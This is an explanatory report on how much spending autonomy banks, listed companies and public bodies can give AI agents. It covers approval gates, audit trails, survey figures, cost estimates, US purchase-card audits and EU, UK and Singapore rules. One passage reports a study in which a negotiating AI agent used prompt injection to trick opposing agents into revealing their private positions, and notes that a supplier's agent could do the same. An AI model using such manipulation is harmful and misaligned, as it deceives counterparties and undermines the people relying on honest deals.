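# How much autonomy regulated organisations can give AI agents that spend money

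## How AI agents buy things and what regulated organisations must prove

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, using other systems, without a person directing each step. A spending agent is one that can commit an organisation's money by ordering, contracting or paying. Any buyer will want to know whether such an agent picks the right goods at a fair price. A regulated organisation, such as a bank, a listed company or a public body, must also be able to show an outside authority or auditor, often months later, that someone with the power to authorise each purchase did so, and that its checks on spending worked. How much autonomy it can give an agent depends largely on whether it can still show this.

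### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a listed company runs medical testing laboratories, and one of them is low on pipette tips. It needs 40 boxes at £15 each, a total of £600. Traditionally, a technician notices the shortage and fills in a request, and the laboratory manager decides whether the laboratory needs them. An agent with access to the stock system can raise the request as soon as the count drops below a set level.

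The next step is to choose a supplier. A buyer in the purchasing department would look up the approved suppliers, ask a few for quotes and weigh price against delivery time. Agents now do much of this work. *Governance*, an article by the procurement software company GEP on the website of CIPS, the professional body for buyers, says agents are taking on tasks such as sourcing routine materials, generating supplier quotes, judging supplier risk and managing low-value purchase orders. GEP sells to purchasing departments, so its claim that agents do this "increasingly well" warrants some caution. The article does acknowledge that agents can weigh price badly against other factors or miss context. When buying pipette tips, for example, an agent might choose the cheapest box and get tips that don't fit the laboratory's pipettes.

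Authority matters most at the next step, placing the order, because the company generally owes the money once the supplier accepts it. *Delegated authority* is the written power to commit money up to a stated limit and for stated purposes. A board cannot approve every purchase, so it passes the power down. A laboratory manager, for example, might have authority to spend up to £5,000 on consumables but none to buy furniture. An agent can send the order without the manager, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for cloud security, describes agents that also negotiate prices and complete transactions with no human involvement. The company then has to say whose spending authority the agent is using, which was obvious when the manager placed the order. Some new payment protocols include that information in the transaction as a *mandate*, a machine-readable, signed statement of what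 an agent may buy, from whom and for how much.

Agents probably change the delivery step least. Someone at the laboratory counts the boxes and signs for them. An agent can read the carrier's data or a scanned delivery note, but it cannot count boxes on a loading bay without a scanner or camera there. The delivery record may therefore be the only evidence from inside the company that doesn't come from the agent.

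Now suppose 36 boxes arrive and the supplier bills for 40. A clerk in accounts payable, the team that handles suppliers' bills, would catch this with a *three-way match*, which compares the order (40), the delivery record (36) and the invoice (40) before payment. The clerk would then hold the invoice and ask the supplier for the four missing boxes or a £60 credit. An agent can both make the comparison and write to the supplier. *Finance Leaders Are Ready to Increase AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that 67% of finance teams already use AI in accounts payable, though only 39% have built the operating model to use it at scale.

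The match does not catch every mistake. If an agent orders 400 boxes when the laboratory needs 40, and the supplier delivers 400 and bills for 400, all three documents agree and the payment goes through.

To pay the bill, one person in accounts payable prepares a bank transfer and a second releases it. An agent with access to the company's bank connection can do both, which breaks *segregation of duties*, the rule that no single person or system may request, approve, pay for and record the same purchase. The rule means that a manager who invents a supplier needs an accomplice, and that several people have a chance to catch an honest mistake. *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026), from the payments trade publication PYMNTS, warns that a company can undo decades of such controls by giving one AI access to email, procurement, the main accounting system and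 payments. Splitting the work between two agents helps if they have separate logins and permissions, but one well-forged invoice might still fool both if they run on the same model.

Finally, a bookkeeper records the cost as laboratory consumables, in the right month and against the right department. An agent can post that entry too. A mistake may not lose any money, but it puts a wrong number into accounts that investors rely on.

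### Preventing, detecting and proving

A *control* is a step meant to prevent error or fraud, or to detect it in time. Examples include the three-way match and segregation of duties. Most of the argument about autonomy concerns two other controls. An *approval gate* is a point where the agent must stop until a person approves. *After-the-fact review* means checking all or a sample of the agent's purchases after it has made them.

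With an approval gate, the order for pipette tips waits in the manager's inbox, perhaps over a weekend, while the shelf empties. With after-the-fact review, the tips arrive on time, but the manager doesn't discover the 400 boxes until checking last month's orders. *Agentic AI is spending your clients' money* (Randall, 2026) quotes Michael Heric, a partner at the consultancy Bain, who says a dashboard of yesterday's spending "can explain an overrun. It can't prevent one." This matters less when the company can undo the transaction. A supplier may well take back unopened boxes, but money transferred to a fraudster is often gone for good. A purchasing system can also block some orders without a person's involvement, such as those above £1,000 or to a supplier that is not on the approved list.

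The *audit trail* is the set of records that lets a third party reconstruct who or what carried out each step of a purchase, and on what authority. For the pipette tips, it would include the stock count behind the request, the quotes, the order, the approver's name and the time of approval, the delivery note, the invoice, the transfer and the accounting entry. When an agent is involved, the trail should also include its identity, its instructions and its limits at the time. If the agent works through the laboratory manager's login, every record shows the manager, even for orders the manager never saw. In a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) published in March, 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish human activity from that of AI agents. Aembit, which sells software for managing such access, paid for the survey and so had an interest in the result, but even a much lower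 figure would worry an auditor.

Auditors test a control in two ways, commonly against the framework of COSO, a US committee on internal control. Suppose a company's rule is that a manager must approve any order above £500 before it goes out. The auditor first tests the rule's *design*, which is whether it would prevent unauthorised orders if everyone followed it. This rule would not, because an agent or a person could split a £600 order into two of £300. The company could fix this by applying the limit to the total of all orders to one supplier within a week. The auditor then tests *operating effectiveness*, which is whether the control worked as designed throughout a period, by sampling orders from the whole year and checking that someone with the authority to approve each one did so before it went out. If somebody changed a setting in March and large orders went out unapproved for three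 weeks, the control failed this second test even though its design was sound.

Agents make the second test harder. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, notes that AI models may give different answers to similar questions, and that a model can perform differently from how it did in testing as products, fraud patterns and behaviour change. If a company relies on an agent for the three-way match, a clean test in January is weak evidence that the agent's matches in October were correct.

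### Five roles for the person

The Mills Review also includes a scale of autonomy. Sheldon Mills wrote the review for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for finance, which published it in July 2026. The scale sorts uses of AI by what the human still has to do, using five roles taken from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay by Feng and colleagues. The review's examples come from consumer finance, such as preparing a transfer for a customer, but the roles fit a company's purchases just as well.

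| Role of the human | What the AI does | The order for pipette tips |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on demand with a defined task | The manager asks for last year's prices, then picks a supplier and places the order |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | The manager strikes out a supplier that delivers late, the AI reworks the comparison, and they draft the order between them |
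| Consultant | Takes the lead, compares options and recommends | The AI proposes 40 boxes from one supplier and asks whether price or speed matters more; the manager decides and orders |
| Approver | Prepares or starts actions, while the person authorises key steps | The AI fills in the order and stops; the order goes out when the manager approves it |
| Observer | Acts continuously within limits that a person set in advance | The AI orders, matches and pays; the manager reads the log and checks a sample |

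A manager acting as operator, collaborator or consultant still commits the money. An agent is a spending agent in the strict sense only when the manager is an approver or an observer. The approver works at an approval gate, while the observer relies on limits set beforehand and review afterwards.

A single purchase can involve more than one level. The manager might be an observer while the agent matches the invoice and an approver when the agent is ready to pay it. The level can also depend on the amount, with the manager observing orders below £500 and approving the rest. Mills expects retail finance to work in roughly this way, with more automation for tasks that are routine and easy to reverse, and stronger controls for actions that are high in value or matter to a customer. He does not predict that every use will move through all the levels, and a more capable agent does not have to be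 given more autonomy. The law firm Burges Salmon takes up the original essay's idea of "autonomy by design", in which the designer deliberately decides how much an agent may do without its user.

Accountability gets harder to establish as people move from operating AI agents towards observing them. According to the law firm TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, the review considers that the UK regime making named senior managers answerable for parts of a financial firm works well while people are operators, collaborators or consultants. The regime comes under pressure once they are approvers or observers, because it may become difficult to identify who was responsible for an outcome. TLT adds that firms will not satisfy the FCA merely by saying that a person is "in the loop", and will have to specify what that person does, what information they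 receive and when they can step in.

Classing someone as an approver on the scale can also overstate how much control a company has. Mills calls human oversight important but "not a simple safeguard", since it weakens when reviewers have too much to do, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model's output, a tendency called *automation bias*. In practice, a manager who approves 80 orders before lunch is closer to an observer than an approver.

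### How many firms let agents act, and how many let them spend

The best figures on regulated firms' use of AI agents come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026. It found that 52% were at least piloting agents, but only 23% had got beyond a pilot. Among traditional institutions, as opposed to fintechs, 45% were at least piloting them. Firms volunteered and rated themselves, which probably inflates these figures. However, the report also cites a separate Nvidia survey in which 21% of financial institutions had agents in production, so an estimate of slightly over a fifth of firms beyond the pilot stage looks about right for that period.

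The Cloud Security Alliance's *Financial Services Industry Shifts from AI Adoption to Governance* (2026) reports a higher number, with 62% of financial organisations surveyed having deployed agents and 93% of those having granted them some autonomy. The Alliance collected 340 responses between January and March 2026, largely through its own network, from people working in security, compliance, risk and similar fields. Anjuna, which sells software for controlling agents, commissioned the survey. Only 44% of respondents had AI of any kind in production or advanced use, so the 62% presumably includes many pilots.

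An agent with "some autonomy" may have no authority to spend. The most common uses were customer service, cybersecurity, back-office operations and fraud detection, and an agent can do most of that work without committing the firm's money.

There is less evidence on spending itself. The closest figures come from a November 2026 Bain survey, the basis of *AI Agents Are Spending. Are CFOs in Control?* (Gutierrez, 2026). Bain, which sells advice to finance departments, surveyed 150 finance chiefs and senior finance leaders at North American and European companies with annual revenues above $1 billion. Randall reports that 87% of the companies with agents require a person to review consequential actions or anything above a set risk or spending threshold, and 9% let agents run mostly or fully on their own.

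The 87% includes companies that require approval only above a spending threshold, whether that threshold is £50 or £50,000. Below it, people at these companies are observers. The survey covers large companies in general, regulated or not, and deals mainly with the cost of running agents rather than the goods they buy. Its most useful findings here may be that 30% of respondents had fully established spending limits for agents, and 17% could automatically slow or stop an agent that reached its limit.

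Two surveys by PYMNTS's research arm point to more caution. *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) covers 60 senior technology executives at large US wholesale, retail and construction firms, surveyed in May. No firm fully allowed autonomous action. Every wholesaler, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited agents to looking things up. No wholesaler or construction firm let agents execute, and only 5% of retailers did, with human approval, which is one or two companies in a sample of 60. *Finance Embraces Gen AI but Stops Short of Autonomous Cash Management* (2026) reports that 80% of finance teams use generative AI to manage cash flow, up from 16% a year earlier, while the share using agents for it stayed at 5%.

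None of these samples is quite the right one, but together they suggest that few regulated firms yet let agents commit money without a person's approval. They do not support a precise figure. Better UK numbers may follow, since the Bank of England planned the next edition of its biennial survey of AI adoption in regulated firms for 2026, according to JD Supra's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services*.

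Firms expect to go further. Deloitte found that 71% of financial services companies plan to deploy agents within two years, while 23% have a mature model for governing them. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 85% of respondents expected agents to make payments on behalf of consumers, and 65% thought this would require a new way of authorising payments. According to the survey report, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, this is because existing payment methods assume "a human being present to confirm details of the transaction".

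### What a person's approval is worth

Some people hold that approving each purchase loses the benefit of using an agent and adds little safety. Randall comes close to this view when he writes that manual review works at today's scale but will "buckle" once firms run hundreds of agents, and Bain recommends automatic controls that take effect at set thresholds. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance makes a related point about software, where AI produces so much code that manual review is becoming less effective. Others hold that an organisation that cannot show who authorised a payment has lost control of it. Tim Joslyn of the payments company Paymentology argues, in PYMNTS's *Paymentology Says AI Agents Must Earn the Right to Move Money* (2026), that the people in the old process did more than press "confirm". GEP wants people to validate decisions at critical points, and Troy Leach,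 chief strategy officer of the Cloud Security Alliance, expects the institutions that succeed to be those that can prove they remain in control as AI takes over more decisions. Neither side proposes agents without limits, but they disagree over whether a manager who signs the limits in advance has authorised every purchase the agent makes within them.

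## Estimating what is saved when approvals are removed

A company that sets an agent's limits in advance, instead of having a manager approve each order, expects to save money. A fair estimate of the saving compares the same agent with and without an approval gate. Most published figures instead compare a slow, manual process with an automated one, which makes the saving easy to overstate because approval accounts for only part of the difference.

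### What to count

The obvious gain is staff time. If the laboratory manager spends five minutes checking an order for pipette tips, and an hour of that manager's time costs the company £48, each approval costs £4. Removing 40 such approvals a month frees a little over three hours, which the manager may or may not use to run the laboratory better. But the company may not save £4 per approval, because its salary bill stays the same unless somebody leaves or it avoids hiring.

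Waiting for approval costs money only some of the time. A two-day wait does no harm if a laboratory has a week's supply in stock, but if it has run out, it pays for express delivery or postpones tests. It therefore makes more sense to find the orders where a delay did harm, and estimate what those delays cost, than to put a price on every day of waiting.

Companies that approve invoices slowly can also miss discounts. Some suppliers offer "2/10 net 30" terms, under which the customer gets 2% off for paying within 10 days and otherwise owes the full amount within 30. On a £600 invoice the discount is £12. A company that misses it has in effect paid £12 to keep £588 for another 20 days, an annual interest rate of about 37%. Scheer (2026) gives the same rate in *Why Benchmark Your AP Performance?*, a presentation for IOFM, a US training body for accounts payable staff. Despite the high rate,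 faster approval saves only £12 on this invoice, and only if the supplier offers the terms and the company has the cash to pay early.

Other purchases are too small for staff to negotiate. If a buyer could get 3% off a £600 order by spending an hour collecting quotes, the £18 saved would be less than the cost of the hour. An agent can collect the quotes for little more than the cost of running it. But if a manager has to approve each result at a cost of £4, the approval cancels out a 2% saving on a £200 order.

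### What an order and an invoice cost now

The usual benchmark for the cost of processing a purchase order comes from APQC, a US benchmarking organisation. APQC's *How Efficient Is Your Procurement Process?* (2026) gives a range from about $14 to more than $54 per order. For a company that issues 100,000 orders a year, the difference is about $4 million. SCMR's *Procurement Trends*, a trade-press summary of the same analysis, attributes this difference to how companies organise the work, not to what they buy.

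For invoices, *AP in 2026* (Bartolini, 2026) surveyed 194 people in accounts payable, finance and purchasing between March and May. More than half worked at companies with revenues above $1 billion. Bottomline, which sells payment software, sponsored the research. In the table, an *exception* is an invoice that somebody has to sort out, for example because it does not match the order.

| Measure | Figure | Source |
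|---|---|---|
| Cost of processing an order | About $14 to more than $54 | APQC |
| Time to issue an order | 1 day for top performers, 2.5 days for lower performers | SCMR |
| Cost of processing an invoice | $9.90 on average | Bartolini |
| Time to process an invoice | 11.6 days on average | Bartolini |
| Invoices with an exception | 19.9% | Bartolini |
| Invoices that go straight through | 38.3% | Bartolini |

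None of these figures is the cost of an approval. The $9.90 also pays for entering data, matching documents, coding the expense and following up on exceptions. The software company apexanalytix, summarising the 2025 edition of the same research, reports that the best performers spend $2.78 an invoice, against an average of $9.40. Automating the whole process might therefore save $6 to $7 an invoice, and removing one manager's approval would save part of that.

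Approvals seem to cause a good part of the delay. In the 2026 survey, 48% of respondents named slow approvals as a top problem, the same share as named exceptions. *The State of ePayables 2025* (Bartolini, 2025) reported 49%. An invoice that takes the average 11.6 days misses a ten-day discount, and only 19% of organisations in the 2026 survey said they pay early to get discounts.

However, the average cost of processing an invoice rose from $9.40 to $9.90 between the two surveys, and the average time rose from 9.2 to 11.6 days, even though 58% of the 2026 respondents were using or piloting AI. This may be noise, since each survey had a different group of around 200 respondents. Both figures have fallen a lot since the early 2000s. Bartolini recalls that an invoice could easily cost more than $20 and take more than 20 days then. Most of that fall came from scanning, electronic invoices and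 ordinary workflow software, so a company that already has these has less to gain from an agent.

### Measured savings and forecast savings

Negotiation with small suppliers ought to be the best test of what agents can earn by themselves, since companies usually wouldn't negotiate with these suppliers otherwise. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators at scale and that the contracts they reach are binding. It does not report how many suppliers the agents approached, how many agreed, how far prices fell or which deals a person still signed.

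A headline discount can overstate what a company saves, because some suppliers may not agree to it. Suppose an agent approaches small suppliers from whom a company buys £4 million of goods a year. Suppliers accounting for half of that spending agree, and their prices fall by 2% on average. The company saves £40,000, not the £80,000 that a headline figure of "2% savings" would suggest. It would also want to know whether those suppliers later raised delivery charges to make up the difference, and how much time its staff spent reading the deals. Without this information, the Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone cases are evidence that large companies find the tools worth running, but not of how much they save.

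The same goes for buying without negotiation. In SAP's *Agentic AI can help CPOs automate work, cut costs*, Christoph Menne of the consultancy apsolut describes European customers who are starting to leave low-value purchasing "completely to agentic AI". The article also cites research by the consultancy Hackett Group, in which 21% of companies had agents in production for payables management. SAP sells purchasing software, and the article gives no measured saving for any customer.

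According to PYMNTS, a team led by Jared Curhan and Michelle Vaccaro at MIT Sloan ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents to see which kinds did well. This is the only large set of measurements, but it doesn't cover how much companies save by removing approvals. Warm agents consistently beat ruthless ones, whose counterparts tended to walk away. One high-performing agent used *prompt injection* (planting instructions in text that another AI reads) to trick its opponents into revealing their private negotiating positions. A supplier's agent could do the same to a company's agent and learn the most the company would pay. If no person reviews the deal, the company might record a saving against the list price when it could have paid less.

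Forecasts are much easier to find. BCG's *From AI Assistance to Agentic Orchestration with Applied AI* (2026) forecasts that agents will cut the cost of transactional purchasing by 20% to 40%, free about 60% of purchasing staff's capacity, and improve negotiated savings by up to 4%. It cites only "BCG analysis" for these figures, with no sample or named client. BCG sells advice on making this change, and two of the four tools it presents are BCG-branded. McKinsey, PwC and Oliver Wyman also sell such work, so their forecasts warrant the same caution.

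Even if the 60% is accurate, it is not a cut in cost, because BCG expects the freed staff to move to strategic work, where the company still pays them. BCG also expects the department to add AI engineers, agent builders, specialists in AI quality and compliance, and a hub that handles exceptions.

### The US government's purchase cards

There is a much better record of how the US government stopped routing small purchases through its buyers, although it gave the spending power to people rather than AI agents. Before the government introduced purchase cards, even a routine order for office supplies typically began with a written request to a contracting officer, who reviewed it, collected signatures, made the purchase and handled the paperwork, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards* (2019). Cards became available across the government in 1989.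 A 1994 law exempted purchases of up to $2,500, called micropurchases, from competitive bidding, and staff could buy small items themselves. Card spending grew from $527 million in fiscal 1993 to $19.5 billion in fiscal 2011.

The purchase card saved money, but the size of the saving was uncertain. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed the early evidence in *Acquisition Reform* (1996). A study of 17 organisations found that using the card instead of a written purchase order saved about $54 per purchase on average, with a range from $1.42 to over $142. The Postal Service estimated its own saving at $22, of which $15.65 came from labour and the rest from cheaper payment. GAO found no single figure reliable enough to use for the whole government. The card also made purchasing faster. In one pilot, veterans entering rehabilitation programmes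 waited 22 days less on average because staff could buy their books and tools by card.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the card programme, later settled on an estimate of $70 saved per purchase. A GSA page archived in 2013 uses it to estimate savings of $1.7 billion a year. GSA's *Benefits of the Program* still uses $70 for fiscal 2022, giving $1.34 billion. Wages and ordering systems changed in between, so GSA appears to have kept the $70 by convention rather than measured it again.

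In 1996 GAO saw no evidence that the growth in card use had led to more abuse, and noted that the electronic record of every transaction made close monitoring possible. For *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008), it tested the controls across the whole government. Auditors drew a random sample of 96 purchases above $50 from the year to June 2006, and asked agencies for proof that somebody had authorised each purchase and that someone other than the cardholder had received the goods. A second sample of 96 covered purchases above $2,500, for which the rules also required prior approval and evidence of competition.

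| Estimated share of purchases that failed | All above $50 | Above $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Proper authorisation | 15% | 35% |
| Independent receipt | 34% | 30% |
| Either or both | 41% | 48% |

The samples were small, so the 41% could be from 31% to 51%, and the 48% from 38% to 58%. Still, the larger purchases, which had stricter rules, did no better. Auditors also looked for 1,058 items that were valuable or easy to steal, and agencies could not account for 458 of them. Those items were not chosen at random, so the result cannot be used as a loss rate for the whole programme.

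Individual cases show what got through when checks were missing. An employee of the Department of Agriculture passed more than $642,000 to her boyfriend over six years, until a whistleblower reported it. A postmaster charged two internet dating subscriptions to his card for 15 months. They were the only charges on his monthly statements, and the Postal Service authorised and paid every one. The electronic record that had looked so promising in 1996 was available throughout, but somebody had to read it to catch these payments.

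A failed control does not necessarily mean fraud, and GAO said it could not estimate how much money the government had lost. GSA objected that some purchases made without authorisation were appropriate. It estimated at the time that the cards saved about $1.8 billion a year on spending of somewhat over $17 billion. Losses, including those from higher prices, would therefore have had to reach roughly a tenth of all card spending to outweigh the savings. *Purchase Cards Cut Red Tape but Not Spending*, by the US watchdog group POGO, reports that agencies missed discounts because they did not analyse their small purchases. An agent that sees every order could perhaps avoid that loss by combining orders.

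In the audit, GAO accepted blanket authorisation for routine micropurchases, as long as an approving official reviewed them afterwards. This bears directly on whether limits signed in advance can count as authorisation. GAO also suggested requiring proof of independent receipt only above some minimum amount.

The government kept the cards and added controls. After the audit, OMB, the White House budget office, required agencies to keep written card policies, submit them every year and report misuse. In 2012 Congress passed a law requiring specific controls, penalties for misuse, and regular risk assessments and audits, according to the Congressional Research Service. GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* (2017) sampled 300 micropurchases from fiscal 2014 and found incomplete approval records for 22% of them, but little evidence of improper or fraudulent buying. The 22% is not comparable with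 the earlier 41%, which included independent receipt and larger purchases. The later audit suggests that small purchases can go reasonably well even when the paperwork is poor, though a regulated organisation would have trouble proving that they had.

### When the controls eat the saving

The Department of the Interior had given cardholders blanket authority for most micropurchases. In the 2017 audit, GAO told it to document requests and approvals, but the department refused, saying that this would cost more than it would save taxpayers. GAO replied that the department could set "broad, but not unlimited" authorisations in advance. The audit page gives no cost figure for either position.

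With agents, the usual argument is instead that removing approvals costs more than it seems to, because the company must pay for the controls that replace them. It has to build limits into the purchasing system, retest the agent whenever the model or a setting changes, check a sample of its orders and keep evidence for the auditor. Many firms have not yet paid for this work. Most of the finance chiefs in Bain's survey did not yet have fully established spending limits for agents, so the savings they expect may leave out part of the cost.

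Scheer describes a related cost, the extra work of handling exceptions. In the IOFM benchmarks, automation cuts the time to process an invoice from nine days to two or three, but the share of invoices with exceptions can rise from 8% to between 12% and 18%. Part of the increase is useful, because software catches mismatches that clerks overlooked, but part arises because strict rules replace a person's judgement that an invoice is close enough. Existing staff absorb the extra work, which never appears in the cost per invoice. The figures are rough: Scheer calls them directional, and Bartolini's respondents, many of whom have some automation, report an exception rate above 18%. An increase is still plausible, so there is reason to measure rework before and after the change.

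Suppose the company with the medical laboratories places 20,000 orders a year through an agent, and 16,000 of them are below £500. The company stops asking managers to approve these smaller orders and the invoices that match them. It uses the agent either way, so the estimate excludes the agent's cost and anything it saves by negotiating. The exception rate rises from 8% to 12%, the low end of Scheer's range. All the other figures are assumptions.

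| Change over a year | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' time saved | 16,000 approvals, 5 minutes each at £48 an hour | +£64,000 |
| Express deliveries avoided | 320 orders at £25 | +£8,000 |
| Discounts no longer missed | 2% of £200,000 | +£4,000 |
| Building the limits | £60,000 spread over three years | −£20,000 |
| Testing after changes | Fixed yearly cost | −£12,000 |
| Evidence for the auditor | Fixed yearly cost | −£8,000 |
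| After-the-fact review | 800 orders, 15 minutes each at £48 an hour | −£9,600 |
| Extra exceptions | 640 invoices, 15 minutes each at £48 an hour | −£7,680 |
| Bad orders that managers would have stopped | 40 orders at £150 | −£6,000 |
| **Net gain** | | **+£12,720** |

Approval time falls by more than 1,300 hours and the company is £12,720 better off, about 80p an order. If exceptions rise to 18% instead of 12%, the gain shrinks to £1,200. Paying one forged £13,000 invoice that a manager would have caught would cancel the £12,720 gain. If only half of the managers' saved time is used productively, the company is £19,280 worse off.

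The number of orders affects the net gain more than any of these. With 32,000 small orders instead of 16,000, every line in the estimate doubles except the £40,000 for building, testing and evidence, and the net gain rises to £65,440.

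## Finding out who must decide, who answers and who pays

The company with the medical laboratories expects to free more than 1,300 hours of managers' time by ending approvals for small orders. The law generally allows this for ordinary business purchases. No general rule in the EU, the UK or the US requires a person to approve each order that a private company places. But the company remains responsible for what its agent does, and it will usually have to pay when the agent buys the wrong thing.

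### When a person has to decide

The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the developer of such a system to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, to monitor how the system runs, and to keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

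Even these articles do not generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera against a database, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Access to money does not by itself make an agent high-risk under Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, though some compliance guides assume it does. The list covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections, so an agent that orders pipette tips falls outside it.

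Some purchasing tasks can still fall under the list. The employment entry includes access to self-employment, so it may well cover an agent that picks freelance couriers or allocates their work according to their past behaviour. The entry on essential services includes checks on an individual's creditworthiness, which a bank's agent might run on a sole trader before paying a deposit. A company that uses a general-purpose agent for one of these tasks can also become its "provider" under Article 25, and would then have the developer's heavier duties as well as the user's.

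The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments passed in 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. Since August 2026, a separate rule has required developers to design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This rule probably covers an agent that emails a supplier's salesperson to negotiate.

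When a supplier is an individual, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions about them that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Dropping a courier who earns most of her income from the company is probably serious enough to count, though choosing one sole trader over another for a £60 job probably isn't. The company may still automate the decision to drop the courier if it needs to do so for a contract with her, if she explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. When it relies on the contract or on consent, it must let her give her side, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

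Article 22 still applies if a person merely clicks "approve". European data protection authorities expect that person to have the authority and competence to change the outcome. The EU's Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An agent's risk score for a sole trader might count too, if managers nearly always follow it. The UK loosened its version in February 2026 and now allows most such decisions, provided that the person affected can obtain human intervention and contest the result. Neither version protects a supplier that is a limited company.

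Payment law comes closest to requiring a person. The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), and the UK rules derived from it, require *strong customer authentication* for most electronic payments that a payer starts. The payer must supply two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For online payments, the authentication must also be specific to the amount and the payee. An agent has no fingerprint, and giving it a manager's password and phone would defeat the purpose of the check and probably breach the bank's terms.

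However, a bank may lawfully skip authentication for payees on the customer's trusted list, for repeat payments of the same amount to the same payee, and for some small payments. The most useful exemption for a large company covers dedicated corporate payment systems that consumers cannot use, as long as the regulator is satisfied that they are at least as secure as those that require authentication. If a company sends its bank 300 supplier payments through such a system, a manager does not have to authenticate each one.

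PSD2 also lets a payer consent to a series of payments in advance, but only in a form its bank has agreed to. This is the clearest legal support for the view that limits signed beforehand can count as authorisation, at least between a company and its bank.

Mills is less sure that existing payment frameworks suit AI agents, since they assume human approval. He expects approval at the moment of payment to give way to mandates that people agree in advance and can revoke. He describes the EU as addressing agents' authority through the AI Act and PSD3, the planned successor to PSD2. Annex III of the AI Act leaves out ordinary purchasing, so most of the rules on that authority will probably have to come from payment law.

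### Who answers to the regulator

A UK bank cannot defend itself to the FCA by blaming its AI agent or the company that sold it. The regulator set this out in *Our approach to Agentic AI* on 24 November 2026. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance, whether the firm built the system or bought it. Firms have to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and which controls they need to manage those risks "in real time and in stress situations".

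A bank that learns about a bad payment from a monthly report has not controlled it "in real time". Few of the companies in Bain's survey could stop an agent automatically at its spending limit.

A joint Bank of England and FCA survey suggests a similar gap in UK finance. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 94% of the 105 firms that answered the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring. Most firms are not yet taking much risk with agents. About 80% had deployed agents and 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, but only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as starting payments or executing trades.

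The FCA wrote its statement mainly with consumer products in mind. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) had reported that NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were preparing trials of agents with retail customers. Much of the statement therefore concerns the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. That duty has little relevance when a bank buys its own laptops.

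Under the Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager at a bank has a formal statement of responsibilities and must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in the areas it lists. In a large bank, the head of operations or the finance chief would probably answer for an AI purchasing agent. Policy Authority's *AI Agent Governance*, a blog post from a seller of compliance software, quotes the November statement as requiring senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand an AI system's risks, oversee it effectively, and make sure that its controls and escalation arrangements are appropriate.

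To find a senior manager in breach over a bad purchase, the regulator has to show that the manager failed to take steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken. It can then impose a fine or a ban. The closest precedent, which did not involve AI, dates from 2018, when TSB's move to a new IT system locked customers out of their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks' safety, fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 because he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB was managing its main IT supplier properly. A finance chief who lets a vendor's agent pay invoices without checking how the vendor tests it would be in a similar position.

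The regime deliberately makes individuals liable as well as the company. Mills argues that this could stop firms from treating fines as just another cost of growing quickly. Personal liability also gives a cautious finance chief a good reason to keep approval gates that the company as a whole would do better without.

The FCA has added examples of what it likes and dislikes. It published *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October and changed the page again on 1 December. According to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Latham & Watkins expects the FCA to look harder at firms' use of AI, and advises firms to compare each use with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet them. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer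 control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA wants agents to have clear limits to protect consumers.

Setting clear limits on an agent need not mean approving every transaction. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that, in separate guidance for consumers, the FCA says a person can either approve each transaction or let an agent act within limits set beforehand. It would be odd for the regulator to accept advance limits for a consumer's savings but reject them in principle for a bank's routine purchases. However, the guidance is not a ruling on company purchasing, and a bank would be unwise to cite it as one.

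Banks must also decide how to treat other parties' AI agents. Albu reports that the FCA asked firms to consider whether to accept payments that an AI agent instructs, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so. The laboratory company's bank may therefore refuse such instructions, or accept them only if the company agrees to bear the losses.

### How Singapore and the US compare

Singapore gives more specific advice on agents, but the advice is not binding. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework for agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's access before deploying it, name the people who answer for it, test and monitor it, and train its users. It also advises them to choose checkpoints where a person must approve, particularly before actions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse, such as payments. It warns about automation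 bias and recommends regular checks that human oversight still works.

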